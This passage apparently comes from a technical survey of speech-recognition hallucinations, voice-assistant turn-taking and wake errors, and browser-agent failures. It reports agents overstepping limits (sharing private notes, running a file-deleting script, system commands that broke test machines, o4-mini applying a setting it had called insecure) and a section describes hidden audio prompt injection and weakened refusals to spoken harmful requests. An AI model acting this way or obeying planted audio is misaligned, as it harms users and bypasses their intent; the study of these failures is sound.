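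An invented "thank you for watching" at the end of the doctor's note would add four insertions, or 2%. Repetition can distort the score much more, because insertions have no upper limit. One Malay-adapted version of Whisper that Zolkepli tested had a word error rate of 60.7% on Malaysian speech. On about 1% of the clips, it wrote the same token six or more times in a row. Without those clips, the rate was 33.9%.

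Atwany, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift*, therefore counted inventions separately. They tested 20 recognisers and had the language model GPT-4o mini compare each transcript with the correct text. Whisper large-v3 had almost the same word error rate on US Supreme Court recordings (18.8%) as on medical conversations (19.2%), but GPT-4o mini found inventions in 15.4% of the court transcripts and only 4.5% of the medical ones. These invention rates are rough, because GPT-4o mini agreed with a human reviewer about 60% of the time, and two human reviewers agreed with each other 71% of the time.

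The same study included recognisers that lack Whisper's kind of decoder and instead assign letters to short slices of sound. On conversational speech, one of them, HuBERT, had a word error rate of 21.3%, compared with 15.5% for Whisper large-v3, but inventions appeared in only 2.4% of its transcripts, compared with 7.9% of Whisper's. A developer who chose by word error rate alone would have picked Whisper for these conversations. HuBERT's lower rate of inventions supports the explanation that the decoder is largely responsible for them, although HuBERT did worse than Whisper by both measures on some other recordings.

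### Unfamiliar audio and newer recognisers

Speech recognisers invent text more often the more the audio differs from what they handle well. Atwany and colleagues measured how far other collections of recordings differed from LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook readings they used as the familiar case. The increase in inventions had a correlation of 0.91 with that difference, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Whisper large-v3 invented text in 0.3% of the LibriSpeech samples, 10.1% of those from meetings and 15.8% of those from people's homes.

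More recent systems, which pass sound into a full language model, show a similar contrast. *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR-1.7B invented text in 0.014% of samples on standard English tests and 0.345% when speakers mixed languages. But *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026) reports that Qwen3-ASR produced text for 25.2% of files that contained noise without speech. A model that the researchers had trained to recognise uncertain sound produced text for 4.5%. A developer who sees only the first result might wrongly conclude that the problem has gone away, when the system could still invent text if a customer puts the phone down next to a washing machine.

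Speech recognisers also invent words while people are talking. For *HALAS*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026) had annotators listen to 3,611 clips from companies' earnings calls and mark invented words in the output of seven recognisers, four of them versions of Whisper and three from Nvidia. Depending on the recogniser, 21.4% to 43.8% of clips contained inventions. The researchers chose clips on which the recognisers disagreed, so the rates for ordinary calls would be far lower.

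Upgrading a transcription model can make it invent more text or less. The GDELT Project's *Comparing GCP's Chirp & Chirp 2 ASR Models* found that Google's Chirp 2 wrote repeated, invented text during music in television news, whereas the first Chirp had correctly ignored the music. Salama (2025), in *Updates for developers building with voice*, reports that a new OpenAI transcription model produced about 90% fewer hallucinations than Whisper v2 on the company's internal test with background noise and silence. OpenAI has since released two more models, GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe, to replace Whisper.

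Many products still use the older Whisper large-v3. It gets about 4.6 million downloads a month by Zolkepli's count, partly because it covers 99 languages and its licence allows commercial use. It produced words for 61.9% of 42 clips that contained only room tone.

### Whose speech comes out wrong

An average error rate can hide large differences between speakers. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) compared nine recognisers on about 43,000 recordings. In one of their two main collections, Black speakers had the highest word error rate with all nine recognisers. Differences in vocabulary can't explain this, because the speakers in that collection, who were from the United States, all read the same sentences.

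Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a word error rate of 8.45% for Black speakers and 2.79% for White speakers, a threefold difference. Whisper large-v3 had a smaller gap, at 10.25% and 9.42%, but was worse for both groups. A company that compared only the ratios would choose Whisper, and its Black customers would get slightly less accurate transcripts than Qwen would have given them.

Accents affected the kind of error as well as the number. On recordings of Indian-accented English, Whisper large-v3 inserted 9.62 words for every 100 spoken, ten times its rate for American accents. Many insertions were repetition loops, and others changed the meaning, turning "Perhaps you should just grow sea monkeys" into "perhaps we should just go and see what happens". The five recognisers built on full language models inserted fewer than 3.1 words per 100 on the same recordings, so the accent alone doesn't account for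 Whisper's result.

Silence can widen such gaps. Ginjala and colleagues added silence to recordings, making them a quarter longer, and transcribed them with the small version of Whisper. The word error rate about quadrupled for African accents but hardly changed for Canadian ones. According to *Rethinking Entropy Allocation in LLM-based ASR*, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B also had more trouble with Chinese dialects, inventing text in 0.120% of dialect samples compared with 0.018% of Mandarin samples.

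Speech recognisers make many more errors with people who have speech and language disorders. *AphaVoice* (2026) cites earlier research that found word error rates between 20% and 60% for speakers with aphasia, with a mean of 38%. *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four recognisers in which the best had a median of about 21%. All four left out too many verbs, which could turn "stop the tablets" into "the tablets". In *The PARLO Dementia Corpus* (2026), all three recognisers tested made more errors with German speakers who had mild cognitive impairment than with healthy speakers, and more still with those who had dementia.

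A developer who tests a voice feature on colleagues in a quiet office will learn little about how well it works for the people most likely to have trouble with it. The test recordings need to include those people, and the results need to show each group separately.

### Why a fluent invention gets through

Readers can often work out the right word from a garbled one. Koenecke and colleagues give the example of "orchestra violence", which a reader can easily correct to "orchestra violins". An invented sentence can't be corrected this way because it doesn't correspond to anything the speaker said. It also has normal grammar and often suits the topic, so nothing prompts the reader to replay the recording.

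Software has the same difficulty spotting invented passages. In HALAS, perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under a language model, was only a little better than chance at picking them out, because many were short and fluent. GPT-4o mini rated more than a quarter of the inventions as severely distorting the meaning, even for the recognisers that mostly added harmless words.

Transcription errors can enter medical records through AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the notes. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) describes a patient who agreed to AI transcription and later found a false claim of drug use in a medical letter. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports similar mistakes found by Healthwatch England, a body that represents patients. It counted 27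 scribes in use, none of them regulated as a medical device. A scribe usually combines a speech recogniser with a language model that writes the summary, so errors like these could come from either. A hospital needs both the recording and the transcript to tell which part to fix.

### Testing the guardrails

The simplest guardrail is a voice activity detector, which finds speech in the audio so that the software transcribes only those parts. Zolkepli collected 4,421 real clips in which such a detector found no speech, and Whisper large-v3 wrote words for 99.9% of them. Running the detector first would have kept all of these clips from reaching Whisper. But HALAS excludes clips without speech, so a detector would have let through the clips in which its invented sentences occurred. A detector that is too strict may also cut off people who speak quietly. Detecting a voice also doesn't identify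 the speaker, which is a separate problem for live assistants that must handle wake words, interruptions and background speakers.

Developers can also train the recogniser to write nothing when nobody is speaking. One Malay version of Whisper, whose training included recordings without speech, wrote words for only 9.3% of clips of non-speech sounds, compared with 89.9% for large-v3. But it had also become less likely to write anything when someone was speaking. It correctly transcribed short spoken phrases such as "thank you for watching" 41.1% of the time, against 69.8% for large-v3. Zolkepli then trained large-v3 on both silence and synthetic recordings of the commonly invented phrases. The best version wrote words for 47.8% of the 4,421 voice-free clips and got 82.7% of the spoken phrases right. Its word error rate on clear English rose from 3.5% to 4.1%.

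Deleting phrases that models are known to invent works best when the software has already detected that nobody spoke. On clips without a voice, 53.6% of large-v3's outputs exactly matched a phrase on Zolkepli's list, which includes the one from Barański and colleagues. The list works poorly on real speech, because the most common inventions in HALAS were "you", "thank you" and "okay". A filter that deleted them would also delete those words when someone actually said them, such as a customer's "okay" to confirm an order.

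Jasiński, Barański and colleagues (2026), in *From Text Metrics to Model Internals*, tested other ways of detecting text that Whisper invents, using the HALAS clips. The F1 score, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is high only when both precision and recall are high. None of the checks below used a correct transcript.

| Check | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Whisper's own confidence signals | 23.6% |
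| A language model reading the transcript | 32.8% |
| A classifier using features such as text speed and fluency | 37.7% |
| A classifier using the decoder's internal state | 62.1% |

Whisper's signals estimate how probable the text is, how repetitive it is and whether the audio contains speech. They did badly because they couldn't distinguish inventions from ordinary problems caused by poor audio. The best check found 66.7% of the inventions, and 58.1% of its alarms were correct, but it requires access to the decoder's internals, which developers using a hosted service usually don't have.

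Those clips were unusually difficult, and alarms would be less reliable on everyday recordings. The published scores imply that the classifier flagged about 8.5% of clean clips. At that rate, if only 1.4% of clips contained invented text, as in Careless Whisper, about one alarm in ten would be correct. That might be acceptable if an alarm only highlights a line for a clerk to replay, but not if it deletes the line.

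Another option is to run a second recogniser and compare the transcripts. Disagreement is a useful warning, and HALAS used it to find difficult clips. Agreement is weaker evidence that a transcript is correct, because all seven recognisers invented the same thirteen phrases.

Keeping the audio lets someone check a suspicious passage, though it doesn't prevent errors. Jasiński and colleagues found that their three main types of detector all missed 12% of the inventions, almost always single words such as "was" that only the audio could expose. A reviewer needs timestamps to find the passage quickly. OpenAI's *Migrate from Whisper to GPT-Transcribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe* (2026) tells developers who depend on timestamps to keep a model that supports them, so moving to a newer model can make checking harder. The company also has to protect the recordings as private data. Some recordings are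 too unclear to check, and in HALAS the final reviewer marked 14% of the examples as inaudible.

Before acting on a dose, an account number or a delivery date, the software can read the value back. "Fifteen" and "fifty" also sound alike when read back, so it should say "one five milligrams" and, if there is a screen, show "15 mg". It should read from the field it is about to save, since that value may be wrong even if the transcript is right. None of the studies above measured how many errors this catches. OpenAI recommends testing numbers, names and medicines for exact matches, separately from the overall word error rate. Developers can also give its newer models a list of expected terms, such as drug names, but should check that the models don't insert listed words that nobody said.

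Reading back every sentence would take too long, so this guardrail protects only the values a developer has chosen in advance. Reading back doses would not have caught the mistaken mention of psychedelic mushrooms, which was discovered because the patient saw the letter.

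## Live voice assistants that answer the wrong sound or speaker

A perfect transcript doesn't show whether the speaker was talking to the assistant, had finished the sentence or was allowed to make the request. If a character in a television drama says "cancel the Thursday order", a shop's assistant can transcribe every word correctly and still cancel an order the customer wanted.

### Waking to the television

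Most smart speakers wait for a wake word, such as "Alexa", before they send sound to the company's servers. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, measured how often other sounds set them off. They put 11 speakers in a soundproof chamber and played 13 samples, each 24 hours long, of television series, news and speech recordings. Light sensors on the indicator lamps recorded when each speaker woke. The researchers replayed every suspected trigger ten times, and two reviewers checked that nobody had said the wake word or a related word.

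Over the 13 days of audio, "Alexa" produced about 100 accidental triggers, Microsoft's Cortana nearly 200 and Apple's "Hey Siri" fewer than ten. Siri woke to "a city" and Google's assistant to "OK, cool". Six hours of environmental noise woke none of the speakers, so they were mostly mistaking other speech for their wake words.

The researchers found a program inside an Amazon Echo that scored each sound from 0 to 1 and woke the device above 0.57. This threshold dropped to 0.43 while the Echo was playing music or in a call. The manufacturers' servers checked the sound again with a larger recogniser, but for some wake words this second check accepted about half of the accidental triggers. Even when Amazon's servers rejected a trigger, the Echo had already sent them a second or two of sound.

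Such recordings have led to lawsuits. Insurance Journal's *Google Settles Google Assistant Privacy Lawsuit for $68 Million* (2026) reported that Google had agreed to settle claims that its assistant illegally recorded private conversations. The settlement was still a proposal in August, according to Weaver's *Google Assistant $68M settlement claim deadline is here* (2026).

The counts from 2020 are weak evidence of how often today's devices wake by mistake, but designers still have to trade missed requests against accidental activations. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (Saraswat, Neelagiri and Yadav, 2026) studied 3,667 activations of a commercial assistant, 1,309 of which human annotators judged unintended. A language model used the transcript, sound and context to estimate whether each activation was a mistake. When the assistant ignored activations that the model rated as mistakes with at least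 85% confidence, it stopped 55% of the unintended ones. But it also ignored 21% of genuine requests made in noise or other difficult conditions, compared with 6% of those in clear audio. At a 90% threshold, it ignored 11% of genuine requests made in difficult conditions but stopped only 25% of unintended activations.

The researchers then let the system learn from users' reactions, such as saying "stop" or repeating a command. At the 90% setting, it now stopped 41% of unintended activations and ignored 6.5% of the difficult requests. The test included some cases the system had learned from, so the gain for new cases may be smaller.

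### Judging who is being addressed

Some newer assistants listen continuously, so they have to judge whether to respond to each remark they hear. In *Duplex-MPE*, Ma, Feng and colleagues (2026) played 2,000 artificial group conversations to eight open speech models. Each conversation had two versions, one that named the assistant in the key request and one that didn't. A spoken introduction told the model that its name was Aria and when to speak.

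The best model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, began answering 95% of the requests that named it and stayed quiet 93% of the time when it should have, but only 45% of its answers were correct. PersonaPlex was speaking after 99% of these requests, but it also spoke in 96% of the moments that called for silence. Even with a flawless transcript that labelled every speaker, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose to respond to only 30% of the requests that didn't name the assistant, compared with 95% of those that did.

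Commercial voice agents make different compromises. *τ-Voice* (2026) tested agents from three companies in realistic conditions, which included sounds the agents should have ignored, such as "uh-huh", vocal tics and remarks to other people.

| Agent | Responded when needed | Correctly ignored sounds | Interruption rate | Reply delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 69% | 54% | 21% | 1.14 s |
| OpenAI | 100% | 6% | 14% | 0.90 s |
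| xAI | 83% | 57% | 84% | 1.15 s |

A shop that cared only about never missing a customer would choose OpenAI's agent, which would also answer the customer's children.

### Why one silence threshold fails

The simplest way to decide that a speaker has finished is to wait for a fixed period of silence. A developer forum post, *Silence Detection VAD*, gives 500 milliseconds as the default in OpenAI's live voice service. If a customer reads out half an order number, then turns over the receipt to read the rest, an assistant with a half-second timer will probably reply to the first half. A two-second timer would allow for the pause, but it would also delay every reply by two seconds, even when the customer only says "yes".

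*When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* (2026) found that the median pause within a speaker's turn in Turkish lasted 0.50 seconds, so a half-second timer would interrupt about half of these pauses. To interrupt no more than 10%, the assistant would have to wait 1.38 seconds after every turn, whereas people usually reply within about 0.2 seconds. *The Trade-off Was in the Labels* (2026) found that pauses within turns and gaps between turns overlapped almost completely in length, and that pauses within turns tended to be longer. An assistant can therefore tell very little from the length of a silence about whether the speaker has finished.

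OpenAI's *Voice activity detection (VAD)* describes a second, "semantic" mode, in which a model uses the speaker's words to judge whether they have finished. According to OpenAI's *server events*, this mode waits longer if the speaker trails off with "uhhm".

*TurnBench* (Jiang, Sanabria and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 systems on conversations between pairs of voice actors. Three annotators had labelled each conversation. Four of the results follow.

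| System | Turn ends detected | Pauses mistaken for turn ends | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, silence only | 95.5% | 52.5% | 0.28 s |
| OpenAI, semantic | 30.3% | 1.8% | 0.79 s |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | 65.7% | 2.2% | 1.23 s |
| VAP | 84.5% | 5.5% | 0.37 s |

VAP is a research model that predicts who will speak next. Its advantage comes partly from the test, because the researchers tuned its threshold on similar conversations but used the commercial systems as supplied. They counted any detection more than three seconds late as a miss, so OpenAI's semantic mode may have eventually recognised some of the endings counted as missed. Gemini's delay includes the time taken to produce a reply and send it over the network.

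*InteractionBench* (2026) shows that testing only whether an assistant replies promptly can mislead. A pipeline of separate components replied on time at all 30 turn ends but also interrupted all 30 pauses. GPT-Live replied on time at 29 of 30 turn ends and stayed silent through 23 of 30 pauses. Gemini Live replied on time at 27 of 28 turn ends and stayed silent through 13 of 28 pauses.

The assistant also has to notice when someone interrupts it. "Uh-huh" usually means carry on and "no, wait" means stop, but the two are hard to tell apart at the first sound. In TurnBench, OpenAI's silence-only mode detected 99% of interruptions with a median delay of 0.18 seconds, but it also reacted to 46% of acknowledgements and noises. VAP took about a second, detected 94.5% of interruptions and reacted to 10.7% of the other sounds. A one-second delay may be acceptable in conversation, since people who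 were interrupted typically kept talking for about 1.5 seconds. It could be too long if the assistant cancels an order while still reading out the details, so the software should not cancel the order until the customer has had time to object.

### Sound without a reliable sender

A microphone combines sound from the customer, a bystander, the television and anything played at the other end of a call into one signal. Unlike an email, which at least has a sender's address, though possibly a forged one, that signal has no label to show whose words count as instructions.

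Transcripts usually omit audible evidence about the speaker. In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) kept the words of simulated calls the same and changed only the sound, in ways that changed the right action. In one of the 183 scenarios, a child's voice places a bet. In others, a second voice tells the caller what to say, which is a warning sign in US guidance on fraud against older people. Whisper's transcripts left out 35 of the 36 second voices.

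Models that take audio directly did somewhat better than a pipeline that read only a transcript. When the sound called for a protective step, the 28 systems tested still carried out the routine request 41% of the time, compared with 58% for the pipeline. Failure to recognise the sound doesn't fully explain these errors. The four leading systems all recognised a medical monitor beeping behind a request to disconnect a customer's supply, yet three of them scheduled the disconnection. Some scenarios gave no rule for such a sound, and adding one raised the share of correct actions by 17 percentage points in both models Mangla tried it on. The voices were synthetic, so the rates could differ on real calls.

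### Planted speech and spoken requests

Because the microphone accepts sound from anyone, an attacker can use it for indirect prompt injection. *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) shows that instructions hidden in ordinary-sounding audio can make a model ignore its user's request. People may notice nothing wrong, and the instructions may not appear in a separate transcript, so a filter that checks only the transcript could miss them. *AudioGuard* (2026) presents a filter that checks the sound separately from the meaning of the words. The filter was 93.6% accurate on its developers' speech test and 86.2% accurate on another collection, but these tests measured detection of harmful speech and sounds, so they don't show how well it would detect hidden commands.

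Safety training on text carries over only partly to speech. *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models Under Speaker Emotional Variations* (2025) found that most of the models it tested refused harmful requests less often, and gave more unsafe answers, when the requests were spoken. The rate of unsafe answers also varied with the speaker's emotion. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, the difference between the safest and least safe emotion was about as large as its average rate.

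Further training can make a voice model more or less likely to comply with harmful requests, even when the training material is harmless. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), an audio model called AF3 initially complied with 7.7% of harmful test requests. Training on harmless spoken questions raised this to 20.2%, while training on transcripts of the same questions lowered it to 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, by contrast, text training did more damage on average. The paper attributes the difference to how each model converts sound into its internal representation. A developer who adapts a voice model therefore needs to repeat the refusal tests with spoken requests, whichever kind of data the training used.

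### What voice alone should be able to do

Speaker verification compares a voice with a stored sample. Schönherr and colleagues note that smart speakers' voice profiles are meant for convenience, not security, because a similar voice or a recording can fool them. A cloned voice, which software generates from samples of someone's speech, poses the same problem but is more flexible. Filters tuned to one person's voice still help against accidents, and *A Survey of Full-Duplex Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) lists them among the ways to exclude televisions and bystanders. But such a filter could shut out a carer who speaks for the customer, or a customer whose voice has changed after a stroke. It also doesn't protect against fraud when the right person is repeating a fraudster's words.

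With push-to-talk, the user presses a button before speaking. If they hold it until they finish, the assistant doesn't have to guess where the turn ends. A button doesn't prevent all accidental input, though. *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures* (Schneider, Mercier and colleagues, 2026) examines a smartwatch assistant whose users, mostly aged 60 to 90, start it by touching the screen. The assistant also opens the microphone itself after some reminders. It failed to understand 6% to 7% of requests, and 71% of the 3,030 distinct failed utterances were unintended, often background speech.

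One of the best filters that Schneider and colleagues tested on these utterances would have silently dropped 10% of the genuine requests, which is a serious risk on a watch that also places emergency calls. Push-to-talk prevents hands-free use, which is a nuisance for someone who is cooking and may make the assistant unusable for someone who can't press a button.

Asking the customer to say "yes" catches many honest mistakes, but an attacker who can plant a request can also plant the "yes". The shop could show the order on the customer's phone and wait for a tap, which sound from the television can't produce. A cloned voice wouldn't be enough unless the attacker also controlled the phone. However, the customer has to have the phone nearby and be able to see and touch it, which excludes some of the people who rely on voice most. The shop could instead call the customer's registered number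 and ask for a spoken answer, though anyone who picked up could give it.

The shop can save these checks for requests that could do harm. Voice alone might be enough to ask when a parcel will arrive, but not to change the delivery address. An action gate in ordinary code should enforce such limits, since Mangla's results show that a model can detect a reason to stop and still carry on. A complete ban on cancelling by voice would leave some disabled customers dependent on another person. The shop could let them approve certain actions in advance, or hold each cancellation for an hour and announce it so that they can reverse it. The watch, however, should connect a plausible emergency call without a second check, because missing a real emergency is much worse than answering a false alarm.

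## Browser agents that misread a page with no attacker present

After a browser agent understands a request, it still has to carry it out on pages designed for people. Even if no one has tampered with the page, the agent can miss something any customer would see, click where a button used to be, or continue when the page shows that the task is impossible.

### Three views of a checkout page

Suppose a customer asks an agent to buy a lamp for no more than $50 in total. The shop's checkout page shows the price as an image and disables the "Place order" button until the customer accepts the terms. It also has a gift-message field hidden until the customer ticks a box, and a delivery charge shown only further down the page. The agent may receive the page's code (HTML), its accessibility tree or a screenshot.

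| On the page | Page code | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price as an image | The image's address, perhaps a description | The description, if the shop wrote one | The price |
| Disabled button | Usually marked as disabled | Usually marked as disabled | A grey button, which may look like a style choice |
| Hidden gift-message field | Present, perhaps with no obvious sign that it is hidden | Normally absent | Absent |
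| Delivery charge further down | Present | Present | Absent until the agent scrolls |

An agent that reads the tree may never receive the price, while one that uses screenshots may approve a $48 lamp before the $6 delivery charge appears in a screenshot. *Region4Web* (2026) tries to fill gaps in the tree by adding an image's address when the image has no description, but an address rarely contains the price.

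The page's code is the most complete text, but it is often too long to be practical. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Vardanyan, the founder of a company that makes such an agent, describes a form field for a parcel's weight that takes up more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines of the accessibility tree. When dialogs overlap, however, the tree may not show which one is on top, so the agent may click something behind an open dialog. Like Playwright, Vardanyan's agent therefore uses the tree by default and screenshots only when needed.

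An agent can also give up because the content it needs is outside the visible area. *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software* (2026) describes an agent that needed a table column called "topics", which it could have reached by scrolling sideways. It repeatedly concluded that the column didn't exist, then stopped. Missing, outdated or mismatched screen information from the agent's tools accounted for 26.3% of the failures in that study.

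### When the text and the picture disagree

Giving an agent both text and a screenshot helps only if it handles contradictions between them well. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?*, collected 225 contradictions from 38 live websites without altering the pages. Some came from labels that described a button in different words from the screen, and these rarely misled the models. Others arose because a clock, counter or price ticker updated between the capture of the code and the screenshot. Four open models gave the outdated value in 38% to 88% of these cases, although they read the screen correctly about 95% of the time when given only the screenshot.

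Telling a model to trust the screenshot helped when it only had to report what a page showed, but barely helped when it had to click an item by choosing it from the text list. When the researchers swapped labels in the text, the four models still chose wrong at least 95% of the time.

A more effective guardrail cropped the screenshot to the chosen item and checked that it was the right one. If it wasn't, the software searched the screen for the right one. Error rates fell from 96–100% to 56–75%. That is still far too high for a checkout, though the cases were deliberately difficult and the models fairly small.

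### TimeWarp

A redesign can break an agent that worked the day before. *TimeWarp* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) tests for this problem with an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each with six interfaces based on different eras of web design. Some of the oldest interfaces put the search box at the bottom of the page. The fifth, a present-day design, replaces some labelled controls with icons and shows pop-up advertisements in the shop. The content and goals stay the same, so differences in an agent's results between versions come from the interface. The 231 goals make 1,386 tasks across the six versions, and people scored 97.1% on every version.

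The results below are for Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model that reads text and images. The marked screenshots had numbered labels on the items the agent could click.

| View | Version 1 (oldest) | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Version 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | 27.8% | 23.3% | 22.6% | 24.6% | 20.4% | 27.2% |
| Accessibility tree | 20.7% | 22.0% | 24.6% | 27.5% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
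| Marked screenshot | 2.6% | 4.5% | 7.8% | 21.4% | 14.2% | 21.0% |

With marked screenshots, the model scored about eight times as high on the fourth version as on the first. With text, its scores varied much less, probably because redesigns change a page's appearance more than its structure. Old pages can be awkward to look at but have simple code. Gemma-3 12B was less sensitive to the version, scoring between 7.4% and 14.8% on marked screenshots. The study tested only models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, so its low scores are weak evidence about today's leading agents.

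Training on one design can make an agent worse at others. The text model Qwen-3 4B scored 18.8% on the fifth version before training and 9.7% after training on only the first. When Ishmam and Marino trained it on the first five versions, its score on the sixth, which it had not seen, rose from 23.0% to 29.7%. A shop that trains an agent on its current site should therefore include other layouts in the training and repeat its tests after each redesign.

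### Clicking on a screen that has changed

A page can also change in the few seconds between the agent looking at it and clicking on it. Suppose the agent buying the lamp works from screenshots.

1. The agent takes a screenshot and finds the "Place order" button.
2. The model spends several seconds choosing its next action, then returns the button's coordinates.
3. Meanwhile, a banner finishes loading at the top of the page and pushes everything down. "Add gift wrap" is now at those coordinates.
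4. The software clicks there, and the browser reports no error because the click has landed on a working button.
5. The agent continues as if it had placed the order.

tianpan.co's *The GUI Agent That Clicked the Right Button on the Wrong Screen* describes the same problem with lists that reorder and panels that are still sliding into place. Better grounding wouldn't prevent it, because the agent chose the right spot on the screen it saw.

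*Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites an average delay of 6.51 seconds between observation and action on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks. In their own OSWorld test, the researchers classed 17.4% of an agent's steps as stale, meaning a change on the screen had invalidated the action before the agent took it.

Using element references instead of coordinates prevents some of these errors, because a tool such as Playwright rejects an expired reference. But *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) points out that a button can stay in place while the information around it changes. If the lamp's price rises from $48 to $55 after the agent reads the page but before it clicks, the reference to "Place order" may still work, and the agent would then exceed the customer's limit.

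An agent can also miss a message that appears and disappears between screenshots. In an example from *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments* (2026), a page briefly displayed an instruction to click "Refresh" after an error. The agent never saw it and kept clicking "Login".

An agent can respond on time and still miss a target that has moved. In *One Step, Four Clocks*, Chen and Wang (2026) asked an agent to click a moving balloon. It succeeded every time when the balloon waited for it to respond and failed every time when the balloon kept moving at 8 pixels a second. The failed clicks met the deadline but went to the balloon's old position.

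### Carrying on when the agent should stop

Even an agent that reads the current page correctly may ignore a reason to stop. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) calls this blind goal-directedness, which means pursuing a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The researchers wrote 90 desktop tasks, split equally among requests that become harmful in context, requests with missing details, and goals that are contradictory or impossible.

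In one task, the user asks the agent to share meeting notes with colleagues, but the file also contains private notes, which the agent sends too. In another, the user asks it to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often guess from the names and run the one that deletes all the files. In a third, the user asks for a 20,000-gigabyte section of a disk that holds only 54 gigabytes. After failing in the graphical program, some agents tried powerful system commands, which sometimes left the test computer unable to start.

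On average, the nine models showed blind goal-directedness in 80.8% of tasks and fully carried out the undesirable action in 41.3%. Some small models carried out far fewer of these actions, mainly because they lacked the competence to finish. The researchers had refined the tasks until they reliably produced the behaviour, so these rates don't show how often it happens in ordinary use. The models also date from 2025 or earlier.

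Telling the agents to consider the context reduced the average from 80.8% to 65.2%, and telling them to pause and reflect before each step reduced it to 61.4%. Claude Opus 4 improved much more, from 63.3% to 21.1% with the second prompt. But an agent can recognise a problem and still go ahead, as some of the voice systems did in Mangla's tests. In one run, o4-mini wrote that a requested permission setting was insecure and recommended a safer one, but then applied the insecure setting.

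### Users' own tasks and current success rates

Benchmarks usually give precise instructions, but people often don't. In *Computer Agent Arena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let 1,058 people, most of them paid, set their own tasks for agents on cloud computers. Each person watched recordings of two unnamed agents attempting the task and judged the results. Across 2,201 usable comparisons of 12 agents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest share of correct results, at 52.3%.

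The researchers found several recurring failures besides clicking the wrong spot:

- Agents lost track of information during long jobs, such as converting many files.
- They guessed missing details, such as the location of a file, instead of asking.
- They scrolled badly, clicked things that weren't buttons, or added text to a field when they should have replaced what was there.
- Agents that could also run code sometimes used it for jobs that were easier to do on the screen.

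Agents that asked the user one or two questions won more comparisons than those that asked none or many. Better agents may also be better at knowing when to ask, so the questions may not have caused the wins.

Newer agents do better, at least on benchmarks. In November 2026, Su and colleagues reported that Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Flash completed 66.3% of 100 tasks from OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of OSWorld. It used only screenshots and a basic agent program. Model makers report higher scores with their own software. The same model completed only 39.5% of 49 web tasks in which the page changed by itself, so scores from mostly static tasks may overstate how well an agent handles a website that changes often.

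### How errors add up over twenty steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p, and any error ruins the task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that gets 95% of steps right would finish a 20-step checkout 35.8% of the time.

But an agent can correct some mistakes, for example by noticing the wrong lamp in the basket and removing it. If the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the formula becomes (p + (1 − p)r)ⁿ. The last column below assumes r = 0.6 and ignores the extra steps that repairs take.

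| Steps right first time | 20 steps, no recovery | 20 steps, 60% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 35.8% | 66.8% |
| 98% | 66.8% | 85.2% |
| 99% | 81.8% | 92.3% |

Repairing 60% of errors has the same effect here as cutting the error rate from 5% to 2%. The simple product therefore underestimates how often an agent that can recover will finish, but agents don't always recover. Zhang and colleagues gave three small models misleading text at the first step of a short web task and accurate information afterwards. When the task normally took one step, the models recovered in 41% to 63% of cases. When it took two or more, they recovered in at most 3%, because the wrong click had changed the page and the models didn't find their way back. With 3% recovery, the agent in the table's first row would finish only 37% of the time.

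Agents also need to be careful when they backtrack. *WebOperator* (2025) describes an agent that checks whether an item it used earlier is still there and still means the same thing before repeating the action, although such a check can't undo a payment.

Both formulas also assume that every step is equally difficult and that errors are independent. Su and colleagues' results suggest otherwise. They ran each of the 100 desktop tasks three times, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash solved 82% of them at least once. If every task had the same 66.3% chance of success on each run, it would have solved about 96%. The agent evidently fails some tasks repeatedly, so running it again helps less than the average success rate suggests.

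### Guardrails before and after a click

Software can take a new screenshot just before each click and cancel the click if the screen has changed. Su and colleagues tested a version that compared pixels. It reduced stale steps on the desktop tasks from 17.4% to 12.2%, but success on the changing web pages fell from 39.5% to 33.3%. The check couldn't distinguish a harmless refresh from a change that affected the click.

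The researchers' own system, NightWatch, uses a small model to monitor the screen and check, for example, whether the target is still there. Ordinary code then uses the results to interrupt the agent's reasoning, cancel its click or let it continue. Stale steps fell to 8.3%, and success on the changing pages rose to 44.2%. The success rates varied by four or five percentage points between runs, so the gain on those 49 tasks is uncertain.

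Chen and Wang compared three ways an agent can respond when a check finds a change: clicking or typing as planned, running the model again, and updating only the position or value in the planned action. The figures are successes in 100 trials.

| Change while the agent is thinking | Keep the action | Run the model again | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon moves at 2 pixels a second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
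| Balloon moves at 4 pixels a second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| A login code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |

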